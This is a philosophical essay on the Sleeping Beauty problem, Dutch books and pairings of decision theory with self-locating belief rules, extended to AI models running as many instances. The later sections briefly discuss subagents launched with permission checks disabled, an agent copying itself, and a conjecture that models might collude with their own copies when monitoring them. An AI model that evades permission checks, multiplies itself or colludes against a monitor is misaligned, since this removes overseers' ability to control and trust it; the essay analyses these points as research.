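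Pragmatists can cite Dutch books, the main argument that credences should obey the probability axioms, as a respectable precedent. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so she will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Most philosophers take this to reveal a fault in her credences. However, evidential and causal theorists would agree about the value of those tickets, while the value of Beauty's waking bets depends on which theory she accepts.

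The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that even in the simple case, the argument leaves open what kind of problem the prospect of a sure loss is. DiGiovanni asks pragmatists to imagine a life that consists of a single decision, with no series of bets. Most people would still think some beliefs are better than others in such a life, so they must already accept some standards for belief that don't come from betting. He adds that Dutch books against Beauty need a further principle, such as consistency between her plans and her later choices, which he rejects for an agent who made no commitment in advance.

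### Forged money and imagined bets

In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Bradley and Leitgeb (2006) agree with Hitchcock that Beauty avoids his Dutch book only if she bets as though her credence in heads were 1/3, but they deny that this gives her any reason to have that credence.

They first imagine a fair coin toss followed by an offer to bet on heads. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, someone has replaced all of it with perfect forgeries. The offer looks the same either way, so the right credence in heads is still 1/2. But nobody should take the bet at any odds, because any money they won would be worthless.

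Their other example is closer to Sleeping Beauty. An agent seems to receive two offers, one after the other, to bet on heads at even odds. If the coin landed tails, both offers are real. If it landed heads, one is real and she hallucinates the other, but she can't tell which. At each offer there are four equally likely possibilities: two real offers under tails, one real offer under heads and one hallucination under heads. With a stake of *s*, accepting is worth

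1/4 × (−*s*) + 1/4 × (−*s*) + 1/4 × *s* + 1/4 × 0 = −*s*/4.

She should bet on heads only if she would win at least twice what she could lose. Those odds normally go with a credence of 1/3, but her credence is 1/2, and her experiences are the same under heads and tails. Replacing the hallucination with sleep and adding amnesia turns the case into Sleeping Beauty. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that betting odds are a poor guide to credence if the size or existence of a bet depends on the outcome and the agent can't detect the difference.

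A thirder can accept this verdict about the hallucination without giving up thirding. SIA also gives heads 1/2 in that case, because there are two apparent offers under heads and two under tails. If sleep replaces the hallucination, an agent who finds herself awake can rule out one of these four positions, and the other three get a credence of 1/3 each. Bradley and Leitgeb challenge Hitchcock to name some information that Beauty has and the hallucinating agent lacks, and the thirder's answer is that Beauty knows she is awake. Halfers deny that this is evidence about the coin, but they and thirders already disagreed about that before the bets were introduced, and the bets have not advanced the dispute.

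In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz disagrees with Bradley and Leitgeb for a different reason. He grants that betting odds can differ from credences, for instance if someone offers you a bet that you won't bet today. But all of Beauty's offers are real, and a causal halfer's odds on them match her credence. Bradley and Leitgeb have her refuse the bets because they add the expected loss on Tuesday's bet to the value of Monday's. But a causal theorist counts only the bet she is now deciding on. Schwarz again compares her sure loss to that of twins in a prisoner's dilemma and sees nothing irrational in it.

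An evidential halfer can therefore defend her view by saying, with Bradley and Leitgeb, that her betting odds differ from her credence, but a causal halfer has to say, with Schwarz, that a rational agent can accept a sure loss.

Rees suggests in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that betting odds, not credences, guide rational action in cases like Beauty's. If so, we can't infer the right credence from which bets are good. Armstrong reached the same conclusion by showing that different pairs of credence and decision theory lead to the same choices.

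### When a wrong belief earns more

Payoffs can also mislead when the agent does bet according to her credences. In *De se belief and rational choice*, Shaw (2013) designed a game, which Conitzer calls the Waking Game, where thirders seem to choose badly and halfers well. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads, and on four successive days, starting Monday, if it lands tails. At each awakening she presses Left or Right, and she receives a single payment at the end.

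| What Beauty presses | Payment on heads | Payment on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left every time | $400 | $100 |
| Right every time | $200 | $200 |
| Left on Monday, Right at least once later | – | $200 |
| Right on Monday, Left at least once later | – | $100 |

Always pressing Left is worth $250 on average, and always pressing Right is worth $200. Shaw assumes that Beauty can't randomise and that, having watched many other subjects, she is convinced that people press the same button every time. As a causal theorist, Beauty then needs to consider only two possibilities for her other awakenings, that she presses Left at all of them or Right at all of them. A thirder gives each of the five possible awakenings a credence of 1/5, while a halfer gives heads 1/2 and each tails awakening 1/8.

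| Present act | Value if she presses Left at any other awakenings | Value if she presses Right at any other awakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder presses Left | $160 | $180 |
| Thirder presses Right | $180 | $200 |
| Halfer presses Left | $250 | $262.50 |
| Halfer presses Right | $187.50 | $200 |

The thirder always presses Right and the halfer always presses Left, so the halfer earns $50 more on average. Evidential theorists make the same choices, since an evidential thirder values Left at $160 and Right at $200.

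The causal thirder goes wrong because the total payoff isn't a sum of separate payoffs from each awakening. If she presses Left on all the other days, pressing Right on one day after Monday raises the tails payment from $100 to $200. She has a reason to make that switch on each of three days, although she can collect the extra $100 only once.

If Beauty could randomise independently at each awakening, a plan of pressing Left with probability *q* would be worth

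150 + 150*q* + 50(1 − *q*)⁴ − 50*q*⁴.

This is highest, at about $252, when *q* is about 0.91, and is then slightly more than the halfer earns. That policy is stable for a causal thirder, consistent with the general result about optimal policies. But always pressing Right is also stable for her, and it is the only one of the two policies that Shaw's assumptions allow.

Conitzer removes the coin to show that such failures need not depend on credences. In his Three Awakenings game, Beauty is certain to wake three times, so halfers and thirders agree that each day has a probability of 1/3. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If her other two choices are the same, pressing Right now gains her $100, raising her payoff either from $200 to $300 or from nothing to $100. A causal theorist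 therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, when she could have had $200 by never pressing it.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. It lands heads with probability 99%, and Beauty then plays the game above. It lands tails with probability 1%, and she still wakes three times but receives $100 for each press of Left. Since she wakes equally often either way, everyone should be 99% confident of heads. A causal theorist with that credence values pressing Right at 0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $100 = $98 more than pressing Left, so she always presses Right, and this plan is worth $99.

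Suppose Beauty inexplicably reverses the odds and is 99% confident of tails. She thinks that pressing Right would probably cost her $100, so she always presses Left, a plan worth 0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201. Her mistake has more than doubled her expected payoff. Unlike a lucky guess at roulette, the mistaken credence does better on average, judged by the true odds. Any credence in heads below 1/2 would help her in the same way, though no such credence is remotely reasonable.

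Shaw had already concluded that rational choices sometimes don't depend on these self-locating credences, which casts doubt on using choices to settle what the credences should be. Conitzer's more limited response is to exclude games that require coordination and compare the belief rules only in additive games, where his theorem favours causal thirders.

Even there, Conitzer doesn't think the result settles what Beauty should believe. He can't rule out that another natural class of games would favour halfing, though he doubts it would be as compelling. A determined halfer might also say that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise expected payoff according to her current beliefs, whether or not this agrees with her plan from Sunday.

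To link belief and choice more directly, he considers a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her reward at once, in chocolate, so she has no reason to think about what she does on other days. Suppose pressing Left earns her three chocolates on heads and pressing Right earns her two on tails. A halfer presses Left and a thirder presses Right, each following her credence. Neither is trying to accumulate chocolate over several days, so we can't use a total to show that one of them made a mistake. We could judge which of them chose better only if we already knew which credence was right.

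### What waking up tells Beauty

The arguments that don't use bets start from Beauty's evidence. Halfers claim that waking teaches her nothing new about the coin. The Reflection Principle is one way to make this claim precise. It requires a person who is certain what credence she will have tomorrow to have the same credence today. A thirder violates it, because she knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday, but her credence on Sunday is 1/2.

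Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, accepts this and treats the case as a counterexample to the principle. Conitzer questions whether thirders violate it. Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so it seems wrong to consider only her Monday credence. If she could somehow recognise on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, she would be certain of heads. Her credence in heads would then be 1/3 in three of the four equally likely combinations of day and toss, and 1 in the other, which averages to 1/2, as on Sunday.

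Thirders usually argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 because, in the long run, a third of awakenings follow heads. But half of all experiments have heads, and the frequencies don't determine whether Beauty should think of herself as being in a random awakening or a random experiment. Bradley and Leitgeb consider the thirder's argument weak.

A stronger argument for 1/3 relies on ruling out possibilities, as the hallucination example suggested. The experimental setup gives equal support to the four combinations of day and toss, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday. Some halfers object that Beauty could never have considered a possibility in which she is unconscious. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, replies that she might be dreaming on Tuesday, and agrees that her evidence on waking supports a probability of 1/3 for heads.

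Schwarz nevertheless thinks Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. He asks which beliefs she should adopt on Monday to maximise their expected accuracy, judged by her Sunday credences. If only accuracy on Monday counted, she should wake up certain that it was Monday. But on tails she will have the same beliefs again on Tuesday, when that certainty would be badly wrong, so accuracy on Tuesday has to count too. As with the Brier score, averaging the accuracy of the two tails awakenings favours a credence of 1/2 in heads, while adding their accuracy favours 1/3.

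To decide between averaging and adding, Schwarz imagines that while Fred sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on one of two moons. If a coin lands tails, the machine will also build a second copy on the other moon. Under adding, Fred should wake up 2/3 confident of tails, though nothing unexpected has happened. Someone unsure whether people constantly split, as they do on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, would also grow more confident that they do just by waiting. If the splitting in question were into two each day, ten uneventful days would take her from even odds to 1,024 to 1 in favour of splitting. Schwarz finds this implausible and prefers averaging, but a thirder who already accepts that SIA favours worlds with more observers may not be persuaded.

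On this account, many halfers and thirders are answering different questions. The thirder's credence fits the evidence Beauty has now, and the halfer's is the best update from what she believed before. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, also published in 2025, Schwarz defends the second approach more generally, arguing that people whose evidence deteriorates should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported. Ackermans replies that even an improved version of Schwarz's defence of halfing fails.

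Schwarz's accuracy argument also leads to Lewis's version of halfing, which is vulnerable to Draper and Pust's Dutch book under both EDT and CDT. So if Schwarz is right about accuracy, the most accurate way for Beauty to update exposes her to a sure loss whichever of the two decision theories she follows.

### An implausible belief with sound bets

Conitzer's example of two fair coins creates the opposite mismatch for halfers who use the minimal reference class. Whichever face they see, their credence that the coins match falls to 1/3. Conitzer considers this a worse violation of Reflection than the thirder's, because Beauty always wakes on both days and always has this credence when she sees a coin.

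The violation is clearest if the experimenters wait a few minutes before telling her what day it is. While she waits, she is certain that her credence is about to return from 1/3 to 1/2, although she will stay awake and lose no memories. Conitzer argues that nobody could reasonably hold such a credence, and notes that Reflection was one of the main reasons for being a halfer.

Pittard's reading of halfing avoids the result, but it leads to disagreements between people who share all their information. Conitzer doubts that any general form of halfing is free of odd consequences, though he leaves open whether halfers could accept some of them.

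The odd credence need not cost Beauty anything. Suppose she is an evidential halfer who sees heads and treats her choice as evidence only about awakenings at which she sees heads. A bet wins *a* if the coins differ and loses *b* if they match. She expects to make it twice if both coins landed heads, so she values it at

2/3 × *a* − 1/3 × 2*b* = 2/3 × (*a* − *b*).

She accepts exactly when *a* is greater than *b*, as anyone should if the coins are equally likely to match or differ. Her bets are faultless even though her credence is 1/3. If Conitzer is right that this credence is unreasonable, avoiding sure losses is not enough to make a belief reasonable.

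### Doubts about decision theory and the coin

Pragmatism also ties Beauty's credence in heads to her doubts about decision theory. DiGiovanni's example of an even split between EDT and CDT, which calls for a credence of 3/7, is one case of a general rule. If her confidence in EDT is *e* and she weights the two theories' answers accordingly, her bets agree with her Sunday plan only if her credence in heads is

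(1 + *e*)/(3 + *e*),

which rises from 1/3 when she is certain of CDT to 1/2 when she is certain of EDT. If a persuasive lecture on Newcomb's problem raised her confidence in EDT from 10% to 90%, her credence in heads would have to rise from about 35% to 49%. The lecture was not about the coin, and the coin has already landed.

Dividing her confidence between the two belief rules in the same way would not be enough. If she is evenly split, averaging 1/3 and 1/2 gives a credence of 5/12, slightly less than 3/7. With 5/12, she would accept a bet that wins *a* on heads and loses *b* on tails only if *a* were more than 2.1*b*, so she would refuse some bets that looked good on Sunday. If she instead followed whichever theory she found more plausible, her credence would have to jump from 1/3 to 1/2 as her confidence in EDT passed 50%.

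A pragmatist could reply that nothing strange has happened. Beauty accepts the same bets before and after the lecture, those with *a* greater than 2*b*. If a credence is only a number used to calculate which bets to accept, it can change along with the rest of the calculation. But then Beauty's credence in heads no longer expresses how likely she thinks it is that the coin landed heads, which was the original question for halfers and thirders. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is surprised that people adjust their theory of belief to bet a certain way "instead of just, you know, betting that way."

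### A constraint on combinations

The betting results still have a more limited use despite these objections. Suppose someone thinks that the correct decision theory and the correct belief rule should together support the plans an agent would make on Sunday. In the cases where the pairing results apply, she can then rule out EDT with thirding and CDT with halfing. Her conclusion about belief should therefore depend on the decision theory she already favored.

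For example, suppose she is 80% confident in CDT, is evenly divided between halfing and thirding, and initially treats the two questions as independent. She then gives CDT with thirding a probability of 40% and EDT with halfing 10%. Once she rules out CDT with halfing and EDT with thirding, her confidence in thirding rises to 80%. If she had also been evenly divided between CDT and EDT, the betting results would have left her evenly divided between halfing and thirding.

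The inference also works in the other direction. If she is evenly divided about decision theory but the two-coin example has made her 90% confident in thirding, she should become 90% confident in CDT. These figures are her confidence that the rules are correct, and they do not require her to mix the rules' answers when she sets her credence in heads.

A Dutch book shows an agent that something in her combination of views is wrong only if she accepts the premise about Sunday's plans. DiGiovanni rejects this premise, as does Schwarz in his defence of causal halfers. Even if she accepts it, the Dutch book doesn't show which of her views is wrong. A thirder persuaded of EDT by a good argument for taking one box would have to weigh that argument against her reasons for thirding.

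## AI systems that run as many instances at once

Thousands of people may use the same language model in the same minute. Each conversation runs as a separate instance with its own input and outputs. All the instances have the same weights, so they respond to identical inputs with identical probabilities, but no instance has access to the others' conversations. Tewolde and colleagues suggest treating these instances as a single agent that acts many times, each time without information it has in other instances. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. It makes no difference whether the instances run at the same time or one after another, just as it made no difference whether Beauty was drugged or duplicated.

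The same description fits a program spread over many computers that don't share all their data, and a program that someone else simulates before deciding whether to trust it. It also fits teams because, as Tewolde and colleagues explain, players who want the same outcome but can't easily communicate are mathematically equivalent to one player who forgets.

This equivalence requires a common goal. Two instances that negotiate for opposing clients have the same weights but different goals, so they are two players in a game. Even among instances with a common goal, the four pairings of a decision theory with a belief rule lead to different choices only if an instance can be unsure which of several it is, or treats its own choice as evidence about what the others do. An operator creates uncertainty about which instance is which by sending exactly the same prompt many times, for instance to pick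 the best of several answers.

### One instance or many

Suppose an operator runs either one instance or N instances, with equal prior probability, and gives every instance the same prompt. Each instance can skip a slow check. If there are N instances, each one that skips the check saves the operator a minute. If there is only one, skipping the check loses the operator L minutes. Every instance's goal is to save the operator as much time as possible. This example is not from the literature, but its thresholds follow from the definitions of the four pairings.

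Before anything runs, always skipping has an expected value of 1/2 × N − 1/2 × L, so it is a good policy when L is less than N.

| Pairing | Value of skipping | Skips when | Threshold for N = 9 | Threshold for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | (N × 1 − L)/(N + 1) | L < N | 9 | 1,000 |
| EDT with halfing | (N − L)/2 | L < N | 9 | 1,000 |
| EDT with SIA | (N × N − L)/(N + 1) | L < N² | 81 | 1,000,000 |
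| CDT with halfing | (1 − L)/2 | L < 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only two awakenings, Beauty's mistakes were small. With 1,000 instances, the evidential thirder will skip the check even if a lone instance would lose 500,000 minutes by skipping it. It expects to save about 500 minutes, but the policy loses 249,500 minutes on average. The causal halfer's mistake is much smaller. If a lone instance would lose 2 minutes by skipping, the causal halfer runs the check and forgoes an expected saving of 499 minutes. With N instances, the causal halfer gives up at most (N − 1)/2 minutes on average, while the evidential thirder can lose almost N times as much.

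### An irrelevant request number

Real prompts usually differ between instances in some detail, such as a name or a time. Suppose each instance in the example also sees a request number that is drawn at random from 000 to 999 and has nothing to do with the check. Let N be 9, and consider an instance that sees 417.

The probability that at least one instance sees 417 is 0.001 if there is one instance and 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.00896, if there are nine. A halfer that sees 417 rules out the cases in which no instance sees it. Nine instances are now almost nine times as likely as one by its reckoning, so its credence that there are nine rises from 50% to 90%. Conitzer described the same effect with Beauty's coloured paper, but it is much stronger here because there are more copies.

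The effect on the instance's choice depends on what it thinks that choice is evidence of. It may treat skipping as evidence only about instances that also see 417, or it may reason that the number is irrelevant, so all nine will do the same.

| Pairing | Identical prompts | Request numbers, choices tied only for the same number | Request numbers, choices match across all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
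| CDT with SIA | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| EDT with halfing | 9 | 9 | 80.7 |
| EDT with SIA | 81 | 9.1 | 81 |
| CDT with halfing | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

If instances with different numbers all make the same choice, the evidential halfer makes the same mistake as the evidential thirder. It favours the larger world by a factor of nine and then also counts nine savings there. At L = 50, it values skipping at about +3 minutes, although a policy of skipping loses 20.5 minutes on average. The causal halfer was far too cautious when the prompts were identical, but its threshold is now almost exactly right. An evidential theorist that never updates has a threshold of 9, whichever choices it treats as linked.

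With enough irrelevant detail, halfers and thirders have nearly the same credences, and their dispute matters less than which instances' choices are correlated. If one instance's skipping raises by *s* the probability that an instance with a different number also skips, the evidential halfer's threshold is about 9 + 71.7*s*. Even a weak correlation, with *s* at 0.1, raises the threshold to about 16.

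In their work on Newcomb predictors, Cooper and colleagues distinguish exact copies, which make the same observations as the agent, from decision-theoretic copies, which act as the agent does in all relevant situations. Instances with different request numbers may well be only decision-theoretic copies. If so, an evidential halfer can't avoid the error just by noticing that the instances' prompts differ.

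### Sampling, communication and goals

Language models normally pick their words at random according to the probabilities they compute, so two instances with the same prompt can give different answers. This randomness weakens the evidence that one answer provides about another. Suppose an instance assigns a 50% probability to the shared policy skipping the check 90% of the time, and a 50% probability to it skipping 10% of the time. If the instance skips the check, it should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to any other instance with the same policy skipping too. If it does the check, that probability is 0.18. The difference, 0.64, is the value of *s*.

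With identical prompts, an evidential halfer that reasons this way counts 1 + 8 × 0.64 savings in the larger world, so its threshold drops from 9 to 6.1. When the requests are numbered and one policy covers them all, its threshold is about 55. The same imperfect correlation therefore makes it too cautious in one case and too bold in the other. If it knew the policy's probabilities exactly, it would learn nothing more about the other instances' answers from its own, and its threshold with identical prompts would fall to 1.

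Tewolde and colleagues avoid the problem with identical prompts by having the evidential theorist choose the probability itself. Every instance with that prompt then has the chosen probability by definition, even though each samples separately. This reasonably describes an operator who sets a policy. It is less clear whether an instance in the middle of a conversation chooses its own probabilities. A causal thirder doesn't face this question, because its threshold is 9 for any value of *s*.

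Communication can remove the uncertainty about location. A single message from another instance proves that there is more than one, so the receiver can safely skip the check. If all the instances can read a complete shared log before they act, none of them has imperfect recall, and the pairings of decision theory and credence rule lead to the same choice. Partial communication is harder to classify because an instance that has received a message no longer has the same information as the one that sent it.

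Training or instructions might lead each instance to care only about its own task, and an evidential theorist would then count one saving instead of N. With identical prompts, the threshold is then N for EDT with SIA and 1 for EDT with halfing. An operator who wants the largest total saving would thus need evidential halfers to care about one another's tasks, as Conitzer's twins with a joint account did. A causal thirder's threshold is N whether or not it cares about the other instances' tasks.

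Some systems can also change the number of instances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions subagents, further instances that a model starts to do part of its work, in very rare cases with permission checks disabled. Conitzer's theorem about additive games doesn't cover an agent whose acts affect how many copies exist, although the best policy remains stable for a causal thirder. An evidential thirder that could start instances in its own present state might be drawn to schemes like "buy and copy". Ordinary subagents would not work for this, because they start with a new task description and can tell that they are not the instance that launched them.

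### Phones that should not all agree

Instances sometimes do badly because they act alike. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a company that installs a recommendation system on many people's phones to find out what kind of content to recommend. Each phone acts alone for a day before reporting back. If the system follows a deterministic plan, every phone shows the same thing and the company learns very little.

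Suppose there are ten phones and two kinds of content, and the company learns something useful only if each kind appears on at least two phones. A deterministic plan never achieves that. If each phone chooses by its own coin toss, one kind appears on fewer than two phones in only 22 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so the plan succeeds 97.9% of the time.

The number of phones is certain here, so halfers and thirders have the same beliefs, but the decision theories still differ. If a causal agent expects every phone to show sport, it sees no gain in showing news on one phone, because one is not enough, so it stays with a plan that teaches the company nothing. An evidential agent compares probabilities for all ten phones at once and chooses the coin toss.

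As before, the coins must be independent, so the phones can't share a random seed. A detail that differs between phones can work even better than a coin. If five phones had even serial numbers and five had odd ones, the rule "show news if the number is even" would work every time. Request numbers misled the evidential halfer in the earlier example, but a planner can use such numbers to coordinate instances that can't communicate.

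### Agents that forget on purpose

A developer may also want a single instance to forget. Tewolde and colleagues describe an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, in which an AI driving assistant takes over whenever a human driver makes a major error. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is but isn't allowed to store information about the driver.

Suppose half of all drivers make one major error a year and the other half, the careless ones, make nine. Whenever the assistant takes over, it knows that the driver has just made an error, but not how many came before. A thirder is 90% confident that the driver is careless, and a halfer is 50% confident. In the long run, nine takeovers in ten involve careless drivers, so an assistant that considers only the present takeover should use 90%, but one that treats its choice as settling what it does at every takeover should use 50%, or it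 will count the careless driver's extra errors twice.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that can prove to others that they will forget. Their main application is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer of information needs to inspect it first, but then has no reason to pay for it. An AI buyer could inspect the information on behalf of both itself and the seller, and commit to erasing it unless the two agree on a sale. In the formal version, a player may take a pill that makes some histories indistinguishable. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see the player take it.

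The erasure has to be credible, since a program could keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Outsiders can check cryptographically which program is running there. They cite tests in which a version of this protection on NVIDIA chips slowed language models by no more than 7%. They also note that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing timing and memory access patterns.

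A buyer that forgets what it inspected but knows that the negotiation is over never faces the same decision twice, so it isn't in Beauty's position and the pairings agree. They can disagree if the buyer also forgets whether it has already decided. For example, a seller who could reset the buyer and repeat the offer would create a Sleeping Beauty problem, with offers in place of awakenings.

### What language models answer

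The thresholds for the four pairings apply to any agent that follows the rules exactly. Whether any deployed model does so is a separate, empirical question, and most of the evidence concerns only models' decision theory, not their self-locating credences.

The main test is DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations where an agent's choice gives evidence about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions are factual, with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask what the agent should do. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the factual questions correctly. Its understanding of the theories is therefore unlikely to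 be what limits it.

On the questions about what to do, stronger models tend to agree with EDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirmed this earlier finding for the company's recent models, and found that a model agrees with EDT more often when it spends more computation on its answer. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, found a similar preference using different questions. It varied the themes and payoffs of 64 problems and collected 5,760 responses from 15 models. On average, the models favoured EDT 84% of the time.

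The label "EDT" may be too specific for Mythos 5. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what functional decision theory (FDT) or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that this theory gave the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in ten, including a case of XOR blackmail where it refused to pay. The difference between FDT and EDT matters little for identical copies, since both double count when combined with SIA.

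Some of the questions also measure more than views on decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, discusses a question in which a user has written a machine-learning program and an assistant notices that it will produce an agent that behaves as CDT prescribes. The question asks whether the assistant must warn the user. The model answered "no" all four times, which counts as agreement with CDT, but someone who rejects CDT might also think a warning unnecessary.

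There is much less evidence about self-locating credences. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reported testing seven models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty. All seven took only the closed box in the first and gave heads a credence of one third in the second.

If these answers reflected EDT and SIA, and a model applied both to its bets, it would follow the pairing that double counts. This is a guess based on weak evidence, since the test was informal, with few runs per model, and the models' stated confidence changed with the wording. When the prize in the closed box fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. In another problem, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. All the models that answered it chose to smoke, which simple versions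 of EDT advise against. After some discussion, Claude could sometimes be persuaded to become a double halfer, with 55% confidence.

A language model's answer to a philosophical question may not predict how it bets. No published experiment seems to have offered language models the waking bets, or anything like the choice about the slow check, and measured their thresholds. Such an experiment could detect the two unsound pairings, but if the prompts were identical, it could not distinguish CDT with SIA from EDT with halfing, because their thresholds are the same.

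### Training against copies

Developers could change a model's decision theory without intending to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (August 2026) reports an experiment that trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

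For each of 32 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average result against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers with above-average grades. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperating answer averages −0.07 points and each defecting answer averages 1.07, so training favours defection. Yet if all 16 cooperated, each would earn 1 point, and if all 16 defected, each would earn nothing. The grading compares single answers while holding the others fixed, as a causal theorist does.

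After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 attempts afterwards. Real training is unlikely to resemble this game closely, and the researchers expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker and noisier in more general settings.

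The result also depends on the copies having conflicting goals, since CDT leads copies to defect against each other only in that case. Their goals conflicted because each answer was graded only by the points it earned. If the grade had been the copies' combined points, cooperating would have added 1 point whatever the other copy did, and a copy following CDT would have cooperated.

This matters for a conjecture in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without direct contact. Such cooperation could make it riskier to have a model monitor other instances of itself, but it might also help other agents cooperate with the model. The pairing results describe how an agent with a given goal should weigh its copies' choices, so they don't establish either effect. A monitor that wanted to report misconduct would have no reason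 to collude under either theory.

### Do instances choose alike?

EDT's advice to an instance depends on how strongly its choices are connected to those of other instances, and the available studies don't measure this directly. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes a test that compares separate instances of one model. For example, one instance might give the probability of A and another the probability of A and B together, which should be no higher. Inconsistent answers would show that the instances don't share a coherent set of beliefs, but instances that pass the test could still make different choices.

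The Kimi experiment gives a rough example of how often instances agree. On one DTBench question, the untrained model answered "CDT" in 118 of 997 attempts (11.8%), so two instances given that question would agree on whether to answer "CDT" about 79% of the time. After training, the model answered "CDT" 25.4% of the time, and two instances would agree 62% of the time.

Copies can agree often without their choices being connected. If an instance already knows that each of its copies will answer "CDT" with probability 11.8%, its own answer is no evidence about theirs. Suppose instead that it considers itself equally likely to be the trained or the untrained model. If it answers "CDT", it should expect another instance to do so with probability 21%, compared with 18% if it answers otherwise, so *s* is only 0.03. In the example with request numbers, a connection that weak would raise an evidential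 halfer's threshold from 9 to about 11, whereas a model that assumed its copies always match would use 80.7.
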